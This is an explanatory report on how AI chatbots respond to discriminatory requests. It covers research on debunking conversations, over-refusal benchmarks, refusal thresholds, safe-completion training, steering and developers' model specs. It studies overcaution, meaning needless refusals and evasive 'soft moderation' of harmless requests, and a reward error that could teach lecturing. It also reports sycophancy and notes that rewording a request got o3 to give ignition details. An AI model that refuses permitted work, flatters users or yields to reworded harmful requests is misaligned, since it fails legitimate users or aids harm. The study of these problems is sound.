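Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a closer test than theories about lizards or moon landings, which need not involve contempt for anyone. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,224 US adults who believed at least one antisemitic theory, described in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory, with instructions to focus on facts rather than scolding. Belief fell by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated conversation.

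Another group received only a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The full conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this message did. This result is a reason for replies to the landlord user to do more than label the claim as prejudiced.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports experiments on new rumours, in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, a US political activist. Conversations with a model still reduced belief, and did so more than a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, where little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on questions and advice to wait for evidence. A model could take the same approach if it found no crime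 figures for the landlord's town.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in belief against control (points) | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Theories chosen by participants | 16.8 and 12.3 | No significant fading after two months in the first study |
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | About half of the change remained after a month |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | 7.0 | Fewer conspiracy beliefs about a second attempt two months later |
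| Assassination of Kirk | 7.5 | No significant effect on beliefs about a later church attack |

In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

### Does a change of belief reduce prejudice?

Someone can give up a false theory about a group and still dislike its members, so Rabb and colleagues also asked participants how favourably they saw Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100. The debunking conversation made no significant difference overall, but among the 266 participants who started out unfavourable, it raised the rating by 7.3 points relative to the control group. The researchers estimate that about half of this gain remained after a month, but a direct comparison of the groups at that point found no significant difference.

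*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of conversation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in three studies with 1,358 participants in total. In the factual conversation, the model corrected misconceptions about refugees. In the "interview", it asked participants about their own values and repeated their views back supportively, without adding facts. In the empathy conversation, it asked them to consider refugees' fear and loss, and in the roleplay, it asked them to imagine leaving home and arriving at a border.

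The table shows the change in participants' support for helping refugees, in percentage points, relative to people who talked to the model about cats and dogs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Conversation | UK, immediately | Kenya, immediately | UK, after two weeks (separate study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | 1.1 | 6.9* | 2.2 |
| Interview | 2.9* | 5.5* | 1.0 |
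| Empathy | 3.6* | 5.6* | 1.3 |
| Roleplay | 9.7* | 12.6* | 5.9 |

Roleplay had the largest effect and was the only conversation that clearly worked better than a flyer of facts about refugees. It lasted twice as many rounds as the other three conversations, but it still increased support after the researchers adjusted for time spent talking. None of the conversations in the three studies significantly changed how warm or trustworthy participants thought refugees were.

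The weak effect of facts in the UK seems to contradict the experiments on conspiracy theories, but the difference may lie in what people were asked. A claim that Jews planned the September 11 attacks can be checked against evidence, whereas willingness to help refugees also depends on what people think they owe to others. More discouragingly, average feelings towards the group barely moved in either set of results. A more hopeful working paper, listed by Rand, Pennycook and Costello in *Human-AI dialogue research*, reports that conversations with a model improved attitudes towards Muslims.

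In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), 658 White US adults had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o about Latine immigrants. Some conversations emphasised an identity that immigrants share with other Americans, and others presented immigrants as having both this shared identity and their own. Both kinds of conversation made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group. Participants who saw less separation were also more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but this was a correlation, and the researchers stress the gap between seeing a group differently and behaving differently.

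In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), talking to a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of the opposing political party reduced hostility between parties. A chatbot that spoke as an immigrant might have a similar effect, but its persona would be invented and would represent a large and varied group.

### The people under attack

None of these experiments measured the welfare of the people targeted by the hostility. The higher deletion rates on Twitter probably helped them somewhat, because a deleted tweet can no longer hurt anyone who has not yet seen it, even if its writer still believes every word. Public replies can also make things worse for targets, who may see any further abuse the writer posts in answer. Of the 418 answers that Gennaro and colleagues received, 180 contained more abuse.

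In a private chat, the immigrant families would never see the landlord reply. They would benefit if the user gave up on the post. The refusal at least means the model has not written it, but the user could still write one alone, and researchers have not followed chatbot users to find out how often this happens.

### Public replies and private answers

The results from X may not hold for a chatbot replying to its own user, who chose the conversation and can argue back. The accounts that Bär and colleagues used also hid the language model's role, whereas a chatbot user knows what they are talking to. This concealment may matter more than the use of a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that factual conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

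A public reply could be less persuasive than a private one because someone who admits a mistake in front of others may lose face. Public disapproval can also push people to delete a post they still agree with, a pressure that a private reply doesn't create.

The conspiracy experiments may not show what happens in ordinary chats. Their participants had signed up for a study and explained their beliefs in detail before the model argued with them. The landlord user wants a post and can leave as soon as the model declines to write it. Rabb and colleagues call this problem of engagement a central challenge. The conspiracy experiments also relied on participants' reports of their own beliefs, while the researchers on X observed behaviour.

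Toxic posting did not measurably fall in the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues. This experiment was closer to the landlord case because its participants had a record of toxic comments, but unlike someone who asks for a discriminatory post, they had agreed to discuss their online behaviour.

No trial appears to have tested de-escalation, counter-context and multicultural framing separately in private replies to users who express prejudice. The closest is the comparison by Bashardoust and colleagues, which separated factual correction from taking a refugee's viewpoint. But its UK participants leaned slightly to the left, they did not have to be hostile to take part, and none of the conversations was designed to calm an angry person. The evidence gives a developer some reason to include specific facts and a newcomer's viewpoint in the landlord reply. It does not show how much either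 would add for this user, or whether acknowledging the user's fear first would make them more willing to listen.

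## What does suppressing harmful content cost?

The training and instructions that stop a model from writing discriminatory text also affect people who never asked for any. Some get a refusal, others get a shorter or vaguer answer, and someone who wants to rebut a prejudice may get a weaker argument.

### Harmless requests that look hateful

A model over-refuses when it declines harmless requests that resemble hateful ones. For example, a historian might ask why a 1930s antisemitic leaflet persuaded its readers. A content moderator might ask what "88" means in a username (it is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler"). A lesbian might ask for a slogan for a Dyke March, whose name is an old insult that many lesbians have reclaimed.

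*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse more toxic requests may also make it refuse more requests that only look toxic. Its example is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The problem is harder with discriminatory speech because the wording may not show whether a request is harmful. A propagandist could ask the same question as a historian, word for word, and the model can't check who is asking.

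Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced the best-known test of over-refusal, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything or answering everything.

Developers now report very low refusal rates on their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives overall rates for two models from 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later system card, reports a higher rate for Opus 4.5, which mainly refused requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic reports rates by subject for Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026.

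| Model | Subject of the harmless requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | All subjects tested | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | All subjects tested | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All subjects tested | 0.23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm | 0% through the API, 0.45% on claude.ai |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Disordered eating | 0% on both |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Elections | 0% on both |

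OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, without figures, that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals.

None of these rates is specific to discriminatory speech, and an average over many subjects can hide a problem in one subject. Small tests are also imprecise. The election test had 300 harmless prompts, so a model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of about 1 per cent.

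Refusals are more common on political requests. Without a system prompt, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 2.1 per cent of the prompts in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, compared with 5.1 per cent for Mythos 5. It also scored higher for even-handedness, at 98.3 per cent compared with 94.9 per cent.

A model can also avoid an uncomfortable answer without refusing. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a model is given a description of a scene and must answer a question about it, such as which of two people was forgetful. When the description contained the answer, the same model was right 89.9 per cent of the time, but it was slightly more likely to reply "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype. Its bias score was -0.91 per cent, where zero means no bias. A similar tendency would matter if the landlord user's local crime figures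 supported part of the complaint.

### One model at two thresholds

If a model starts refusing more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them or just more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, distinguishes between these possibilities.

Suppose each request has a score for how dangerous it looks, and the model refuses every request above some threshold. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve. The scores of harmful requests form a second curve further to the right, and the two overlap. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.95) = 1.645. Then

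d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

| Setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | d′ | c |
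|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 1.645 | −0.524 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Lenient | 84% | 12% | 0.994 | −1.175 | 2.17 | 0.09 |
| Better model | 95% | 12% | 1.645 | −1.175 | 2.82 | −0.23 |

The strict and lenient settings have the same d′, so switching between them reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only the better model reduces one kind without increasing the other.

Whether the strict setting is worth using depends on how many requests are harmful. If 100 requests in 10,000 are harmful, the strict setting lets 5 of them through and refuses 2,970 harmless ones, while the lenient setting lets 16 through and refuses 1,188. The strict setting therefore stops 11 more harmful requests but refuses 1,782 more harmless ones. It is worth choosing only if answering a harmful request does, on average, at least 162 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. If 1,000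 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, that figure would fall to about 15.

### What a system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this method to test the effects of safety instructions. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They expressed each priority at three levels of detail, from a vague phrase such as "Be safety-first when responding" to specific rules with a fallback for unclear cases. Ten open models answered 850 requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost.

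The table shows partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation a factor explains after allowing for the other factors. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Priority in the system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014* | 0.188 |

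The system prompts mostly changed the models' threshold for refusing, c. Average c was 0.553 when the prompts prioritised answering and 0.302 when they prioritised refusal, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a roughly average d′ of 2.37, that change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 81 per cent and of harmless ones from 4 to 7 per cent. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse, even though some of those prompts explicitly warned against needless refusals.

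Models differed much more than prompts did. Estimated d′ was 1.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models' samples were too small to rank them reliably, but a developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds should probably look for a better model before rewriting the instructions.

The analysis counts only outright refusals as refusals, which is a serious limitation for assessing neutralising replies. A reply that declines to write the landlord post but offers help with a letter to the council counts as "safe help", which the calculation treats as a failure to refuse. A model that gave this reply to every harmful request would therefore score as if it had detected none of them. The same rule may explain why prompts that prioritised clarification had a lower average d′ (2.28) than those that prioritised answering (2.46),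 since asking a hostile user a question also counts as not refusing.

System prompts that prioritised clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32 to 47 per cent. This fits Piot and Parapar's finding that a specific instruction could turn hateful replies into counterspeech. An instruction can change how a model responds to a hateful request, but it seems to help less with recognising one. The labels are imperfect. A language model assigned them from the reply alone, and a human who checked 105 replies from the commercial models agreed with 69 per cent of the labels. Most disagreements involved safe help.

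### Who bears the cost

Two studies from 2021 found that detoxification made language models worse at handling text by or about minorities than at handling other text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its ability to predict text fell more for African American English than for English associated with white speakers, and also fell for text that mentioned minority identities. The researchers attributed this to the toxicity data, in which the dialect and the names of minority groups often occurred in texts that annotators had labelled toxic.

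In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues similarly found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made their model worse at predicting both text in the dialects of marginalised groups and text about those groups. A model with these weaknesses might misread the request for a Dyke March slogan, or avoid the subject.

These models only continued text, and there is little recent evidence on whether chatbots serve speakers of minority dialects worse for the same reason. The closest newer evidence compares whole languages. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a 2026 security conference paper. They distinguish hard moderation, or complete refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasive, incomplete or misleading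 answers and ethical objections.

| Language of the prompt | Replies with hard or soft moderation |
|---|---|
| Zulu | 33.84% |
| German | 27.63% |
| Portuguese | 22.44% |

German prompts received the most outright refusals (13.3 per cent) and Zulu prompts the most soft moderation (24.9 per cent). The researchers suggest two explanations for the Zulu result, neither of which they tested. Models may respond more cautiously because they were trained on little Zulu, and the programs that divide text into tokens may split harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones.

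Moderated replies from the commercial services were also 56 per cent shorter, with a median length of 398 characters compared with 906 for other replies. Users who receive them may learn less, but length doesn't directly measure lost information. Some of the sensitive statements are hateful, and Lipphardt and colleagues count disagreement with such a statement as soft moderation. When one prompt called gay people a burden on society, Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed and explained why. The classifier labelled this reply moderated, and the researchers agree because the model refused to engage with the user's opinion on its own terms.

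By this definition, every neutralising reply counts as moderated, while a reply that joins in with the hatred does not. The definition has a large effect on the results. The researchers' own classifier labelled 54 per cent of replies as soft moderation, compared with 16 per cent for Gemini and 17 per cent for ChatGPT as judges. For hate speech, 53 per cent of replies were moderated overall, but only 8.5 per cent of replies were complete refusals. Many of the shorter replies may therefore be brief rebuttals, which are not a loss to the user.

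The language gap is harder to dismiss because the models received the same statements in translation. If a Zulu speaker and a Portuguese speaker ask about the same leaflet, the Zulu speaker is more likely to get an evasive answer. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed.

### Weaker arguments against hatred

Safety measures could also reduce the quality of counterspeech, which is meant to oppose harm. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Safer Better?* with 227 messages from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose an early 7-billion-weight version of Mistral because it had apparently received no safety training. In half of the set-ups, they added the safety instruction that Piot and Parapar tested, the "safe prompt" from Mistral's developer.

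The prompt was to write counterspeech of no more than two sentences. Some versions also specified which part of the message to answer, such as its most hateful part or the stereotype it implied. Seventeen volunteers with graduate-level education rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings for cogency, meaning the amount and logic of the supporting argument.

| Part of the message to answer | With safety instruction | Without |
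|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| Average | 3.04 | 3.38 |

The safety instruction made the replies less cogent in every version but barely changed how polite and suitable they seemed. OpenAI's moderation tool also rated the replies about equally safe with the instruction (0.989) and without it (0.985), on a scale where 1 is safest.

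One message said that Black people served no purpose in the civilised world. With the safety instruction, Mistral replied that the statement was harmful and unethical, and that it was important to challenge such thinking and work towards a more just society. This reply took four sentences, although the prompt allowed two. Without the instruction, Mistral replied in two sentences that no scientific evidence supported the claim and that civilisation depends on culture, reason and cooperation. Neither reply is especially persuasive, but only the second gives a reason for rejecting the claim.

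The evidence for a general effect is modest. Of the four qualities the volunteers rated, only cogency differed significantly on average (p = 0.017), and that difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which requires p < 0.0125. The experiment also covers only one small, old model and one short instruction, so it can't show how the much more extensive training of current models affects their arguments.

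Telling the model to answer the implied stereotype raised cogency from 2.78 to 3.27 with the safety instruction still in place, which suggests that developers could recover much of the lost cogency by specifying what the reply should address. The safety instruction also has benefits that this test could not detect, because every prompt already asked for counterspeech. In Piot and Parapar's experiment, where the models received no such request, the same instruction more than halved the hate speech in Mistral's sampled replies to CONAN messages.

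### How users rate refusals

Users usually dislike refusals, especially ethical ones. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. A classifier sorted the replies by type. In an ethical refusal, the model cited reasons such as safety or appropriateness. In a technical refusal, it cited its own limitations, such as having no access to current prices. In a disclaimer, it expressed a reservation but still attempted the task.

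| Reply | Won overall | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The overall win rate for ethical disclaimers is inflated because they sometimes competed against refusals. But against ordinary answers alone, they still did far better than refusals did. Pasch suggests that users accept a technical refusal as a limitation but take an ethical one as a judgement on their motives.

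OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 30 per cent of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11 per cent of the time for flagged prompts and 7 per cent for the rest. They won 17 per cent of the time for prompts flagged as hate, but that is only about seven wins from 41 prompts.

Longer ethical refusals also won more often, with a 9-point rise in win rate for each standard deviation of length. Pasch recommends giving reasons and alternatives, as a neutralising reply does. However, the same increase in length went with a rise of almost 8 points across replies of all kinds, so the raters may just have preferred longer text. Refusals closer in meaning to the user's prompt also won more often, although the gain was only 1.6 points. A refusal that mentions the landlord's fear and the families' homes would probably resemble the prompt more than a stock apology does.

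Chatbot Arena's users are volunteers who enjoy comparing models, and their votes don't show why they preferred a response. The votes also can't show whether a refusal was right, because a user who wanted something harmful might vote against even a very good refusal.

### The case for a stricter model

User ratings leave out the people whom discriminatory text harms. The landlord would probably rate the courteous post about "established local families" above the neutralising reply, because the post is what the landlord requested. The families who would lose a home don't rate either reply. Training a model on such ratings alone would teach it to write the post.

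Permissive models produce this kind of material. Before their main experiment, Bonaldi and colleagues gave the Mistral model 113 unsafe prompts without the safety instruction, including requests for jokes about minorities and for offensive replies to statements such as "I am gay". The model gave unsafe replies to 64 of them. Lipphardt and colleagues report that WizardLM, an uncensored model, reinforced users' hateful statements instead of objecting to them. A model can also produce thousands of variations of such text in the time it takes a person to write one.

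Low over-refusal can have drawbacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when users asked how to make a risky activity safer.

The two kinds of error may do very unequal damage. The historian can rephrase the question or consult a book, while a family turned away by several landlords may have nowhere to live. A leaflet that reaches hundreds of landlords could plausibly do 162 times as much damage as one needless refusal, which would justify the strict setting in the earlier calculation. A crude joke that one user reads in private probably would not do enough damage to justify it.

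However, refusing more requests does not always help minorities. The woman planning the Dyke March belongs to a group that the rules should protect, and the moderator needs to understand the code to remove abuse. Refusing them leaves the targets of hatred worse off, so a developer cannot assume that extra refusals harm some users but benefit minorities.

The right threshold also differs between requests. If the model refuses to write the landlord post, the user loses little that they have a fair claim to, and the model can still help with the break-ins. But it protects nobody by refusing to say whether immigrants commit more crime.

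## How can a model withhold discriminatory content and still help?

Models that refuse equally readily can differ in what they offer instead. A stock apology and an offer to write to the council both leave the landlord post unwritten, but only the offer could help the user deal with a break-in. Developers can encourage the more useful reply by rewarding it in training or by adjusting the model's calculations as it writes. They also publish rules for how their models should behave, including when to withhold a moral opinion.

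### Safe-completion training

OpenAI used to train its models to judge a user's intent and then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They asked o3, a model with this training, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they reworded it to begin "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", although the information requested was the same. A user could similarly disguise a discriminatory request by asking for a "tenant selection notice" instead of a post against immigrants.

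Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than on what the user seems to intend. In the first, supervised stage, researchers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, and a reasoning model uses it to write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompts, without the policy, so it has to learn what the policy requires.

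In this stage, the model also learns to choose between three response modes. The examples below apply them to discriminatory speech.

| Mode | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless. | Giving the figures on whether immigrants commit more crime. |
| Safe completion | The policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright. | Explaining how a 1930s antisemitic leaflet persuaded readers, without writing a new one. |
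| Refusal with redirection | The model cannot safely do even part of the task. | Declining the landlord post, with a short reason and an offer to write to the council. |

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to safety-related prompts, and reward models score each reply for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that fully complies with the policy has *s* = 1, a severe violation has *s* = 0, and minor violations fall in between. A reply is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it supports the user's underlying goals and wellbeing, for example with a well-explained refusal and a relevant alternative. A high score on either kind of helpfulness is enough for a high *h*.

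The table applies the formula to the landlord message, using invented scores.

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested post | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neutralising reply offering a letter to the council about street safety | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, so here the model would learn to offer the letter. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the requested post would earn 0.5, because its helpfulness would partly offset the harm. Multiplying the scores prevents most of this, but a less safe reply can still earn more than a safer one. A toned-down version of the post with *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5 would earn 0.4, twice as much as the bare refusal. The model learns to avoid that version only if it also tries a higher-scoring reply, such as the letter.

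### How the reward could teach a model to lecture

Suppose a reply explains at length why prejudice is wrong and offers the user nothing else. An accurate helpfulness score might be 0.3. If the reward model wrongly counted the moral advice as support for the user's wellbeing and scored the reply 0.8, the lecture would outscore the neutralising reply. Repeated over thousands of prompts, that error would train the language model to lecture.

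The safety score can also be wrong. If the reward model relied on rude wording to detect discrimination, it might give the courteous post about "established local families" *s* = 0.9. With *h* = 0.8, the post would score 0.72, slightly more than the offer of a letter.

One of OpenAI's published training examples comes close to a lecture. A user asks whether they could pay for gum and leave a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model declines, mentions "the obvious ethical issues" and advises the user to save up. The reply is safe and gives a reason, but the user has probably already considered saving up. A developer could mark replies like this as rejected in preference optimisation.

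### Did safe-completion training work?

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether the safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but these models differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence about the method itself.

The researchers used about 9,000 anonymised safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had each model answer every prompt four times. An automatic grader sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning their intent was unclear. It also judged whether each reply was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

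In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts. The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties.

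| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On a separate set of prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

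These results are weaker evidence about discriminatory speech than about crime. About 67 per cent of the 9,000 prompts concerned illicit behaviour and 14 per cent concerned hate, a category that also included harassment. The human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour. In the automatic results by topic, malicious hate prompts had some of the larger safety gains in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3 on them. Yuan and colleagues chart these gains but don't give exact figures. The method therefore seems to reduce hateful output, but it is unknown how much people would value the replacement replies.

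The helpfulness scale also makes it hard to tell a lecture from practical help. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that only educates the user about safety scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. Replacing bare refusals with lectures could therefore raise the average by at most one point. The gain on malicious prompts was somewhat larger, so some replies probably did more than lecture, but the average does not show how many.

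Another rule in OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour would work badly for hateful requests. The model should disengage if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the policy would normally allow the information. The landlord user has openly said what they want, so this rule could end the conversation before the model has asked what happened.

### Steering a refusal towards an alternative

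Safe-completion training changes a model's weights. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as the model processes text. It adds two vectors, or lists of numbers, that push the reply in a chosen direction.

The researchers calculated the refusal vector by averaging the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average for harmful prompts that it answered. For the alternative vector, they used two system prompts to make the model refuse the same requests in different ways. In one, they told it to give a short refusal, a reason and a safe alternative, and in the other, only a short refusal. They took the difference between the average activations under the two prompts and removed any overlap with the refusal vector.

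If *a* is the activation at one layer, the method replaces it with

*a* + λ_ref *v*_ref + λ_alt *v*_alt

where *v*_ref and *v*_alt are the refusal and alternative vectors, and the two λ values set their strength. The strengths change as the model writes. For Llama 3.1 8B, they are

λ_ref = 1.5 × (1 − √(*i*/512))

λ_alt = 1.0 × (1 + √(*i*/512))

where *i* is the number of the current token and 512 is the maximum length. At the start, the refusal vector has the higher setting, 1.5 against 1.0. By token 128, the values have reversed to 0.75 and 1.5. The reply should therefore open with a refusal and move on to an explanation or alternative.

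ALTSTEER intervenes only if the activations for the user's prompt already point towards refusal on average. With Llama, this check caught 76.5 per cent of harmful prompts, and about 96 per cent of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. The check depends on the model's existing tendency to refuse, so it would probably miss a polite discriminatory request that doesn't trigger this tendency.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on 1,345 harmful prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. A reply "leaked" if it offered an alternative but also contained information that could help with the harmful request.

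| Model and steering | Offered an alternative | Leaked, among those replies | Safe alternatives, among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1, refusal vector only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1, alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1, both (ALTSTEER) | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5, both (ALTSTEER) | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

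ALTSTEER nearly tripled Llama's share of safe alternatives. It barely changed Qwen2.5, which usually offered an alternative without it. Llama still answered the safe prompts in XSTest as often as before.

Encouraging only the alternative was riskier, and a quarter of those replies gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Llama offered a "toy" attack on a login system with the alternative vector alone, but with both vectors it refused and offered advice on finding and reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. The equivalent mistake in the landlord case would be to decline the post and then suggest a notice favouring tenants with "local roots".

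Even with both vectors, the increase in leaks is a serious drawback. Multiplying the first two columns shows that the share of all Llama's replies that combined an alternative with harmful help rose from about 2 to 13 per cent. Total harmful help may have changed by a different amount, because the leak figures exclude replies that complied without offering an alternative.

The judge also counted explaining why a request was harmful as an "alternative", so a lecture could pass this test too. The researchers did not report results for hateful requests separately.

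A simpler method did at least as well at producing replies that both refused and offered an alternative. The researchers let Llama answer normally and, if it gave a bare refusal, told it to rewrite the reply with a related safe guideline. On AdvBench, the second-largest of the four prompt collections, 89.8 per cent of the final replies did both, compared with 79.0 per cent for ALTSTEER. The simpler method averaged 1.6 model calls per prompt instead of one. It is also more realistic for developers who use a commercial model and cannot access its activations.

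### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes its intended model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the latest version, released on October 29, 2026, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule called "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also promised not to allow its models to be used for persecution or "targeted or scaled exclusion". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that those commitments remain unchanged in the latest version. A post urging landlords to turn away immigrants would plausibly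 count as targeted exclusion, even if it were written politely.

The 2025 rules gave models much more freedom on contested topics. No topic was off limits unless the safety rules restricted it, and models were to be objective by default but could present any position on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user can override this default only with an explicit instruction. A user could therefore ask for a one-sided essay in favour of lower immigration and get one.

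OpenAI also discourages moralising. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should provide the plan rather than begin with ethical questions about starting such a company. The October 2026 version of its guidance allows a gentler intervention that is close to de-escalation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a decision already made. The same revision removed some guidance on kindness and loving humanity as matters of style, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

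Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Anthropic explains the reasons for its guidance at length because it thinks this is more likely to give the model good values. The January 2026 text does not list hateful content among its few absolute prohibitions, so the model must weigh the harm against the benefits. The text calls for balance on questions where informed people disagree, but not for false balance where the evidence is clear. Like OpenAI, Anthropic treats unrequested moralising as a fault.

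The two companies therefore want similar replies to the landlord message, but one relies on a rule and the other on a judgement about harm. A rule makes the refusal easier to predict, though judgement may work better for wording that no rule covers.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic addresses the constitution first to the model and underplays the effects on individuals. For discriminatory speech, those individuals include people who never use the chatbot.

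Both companies also acknowledge that their models do not always follow the written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited this. A sycophantic model might well agree with a prejudiced user.

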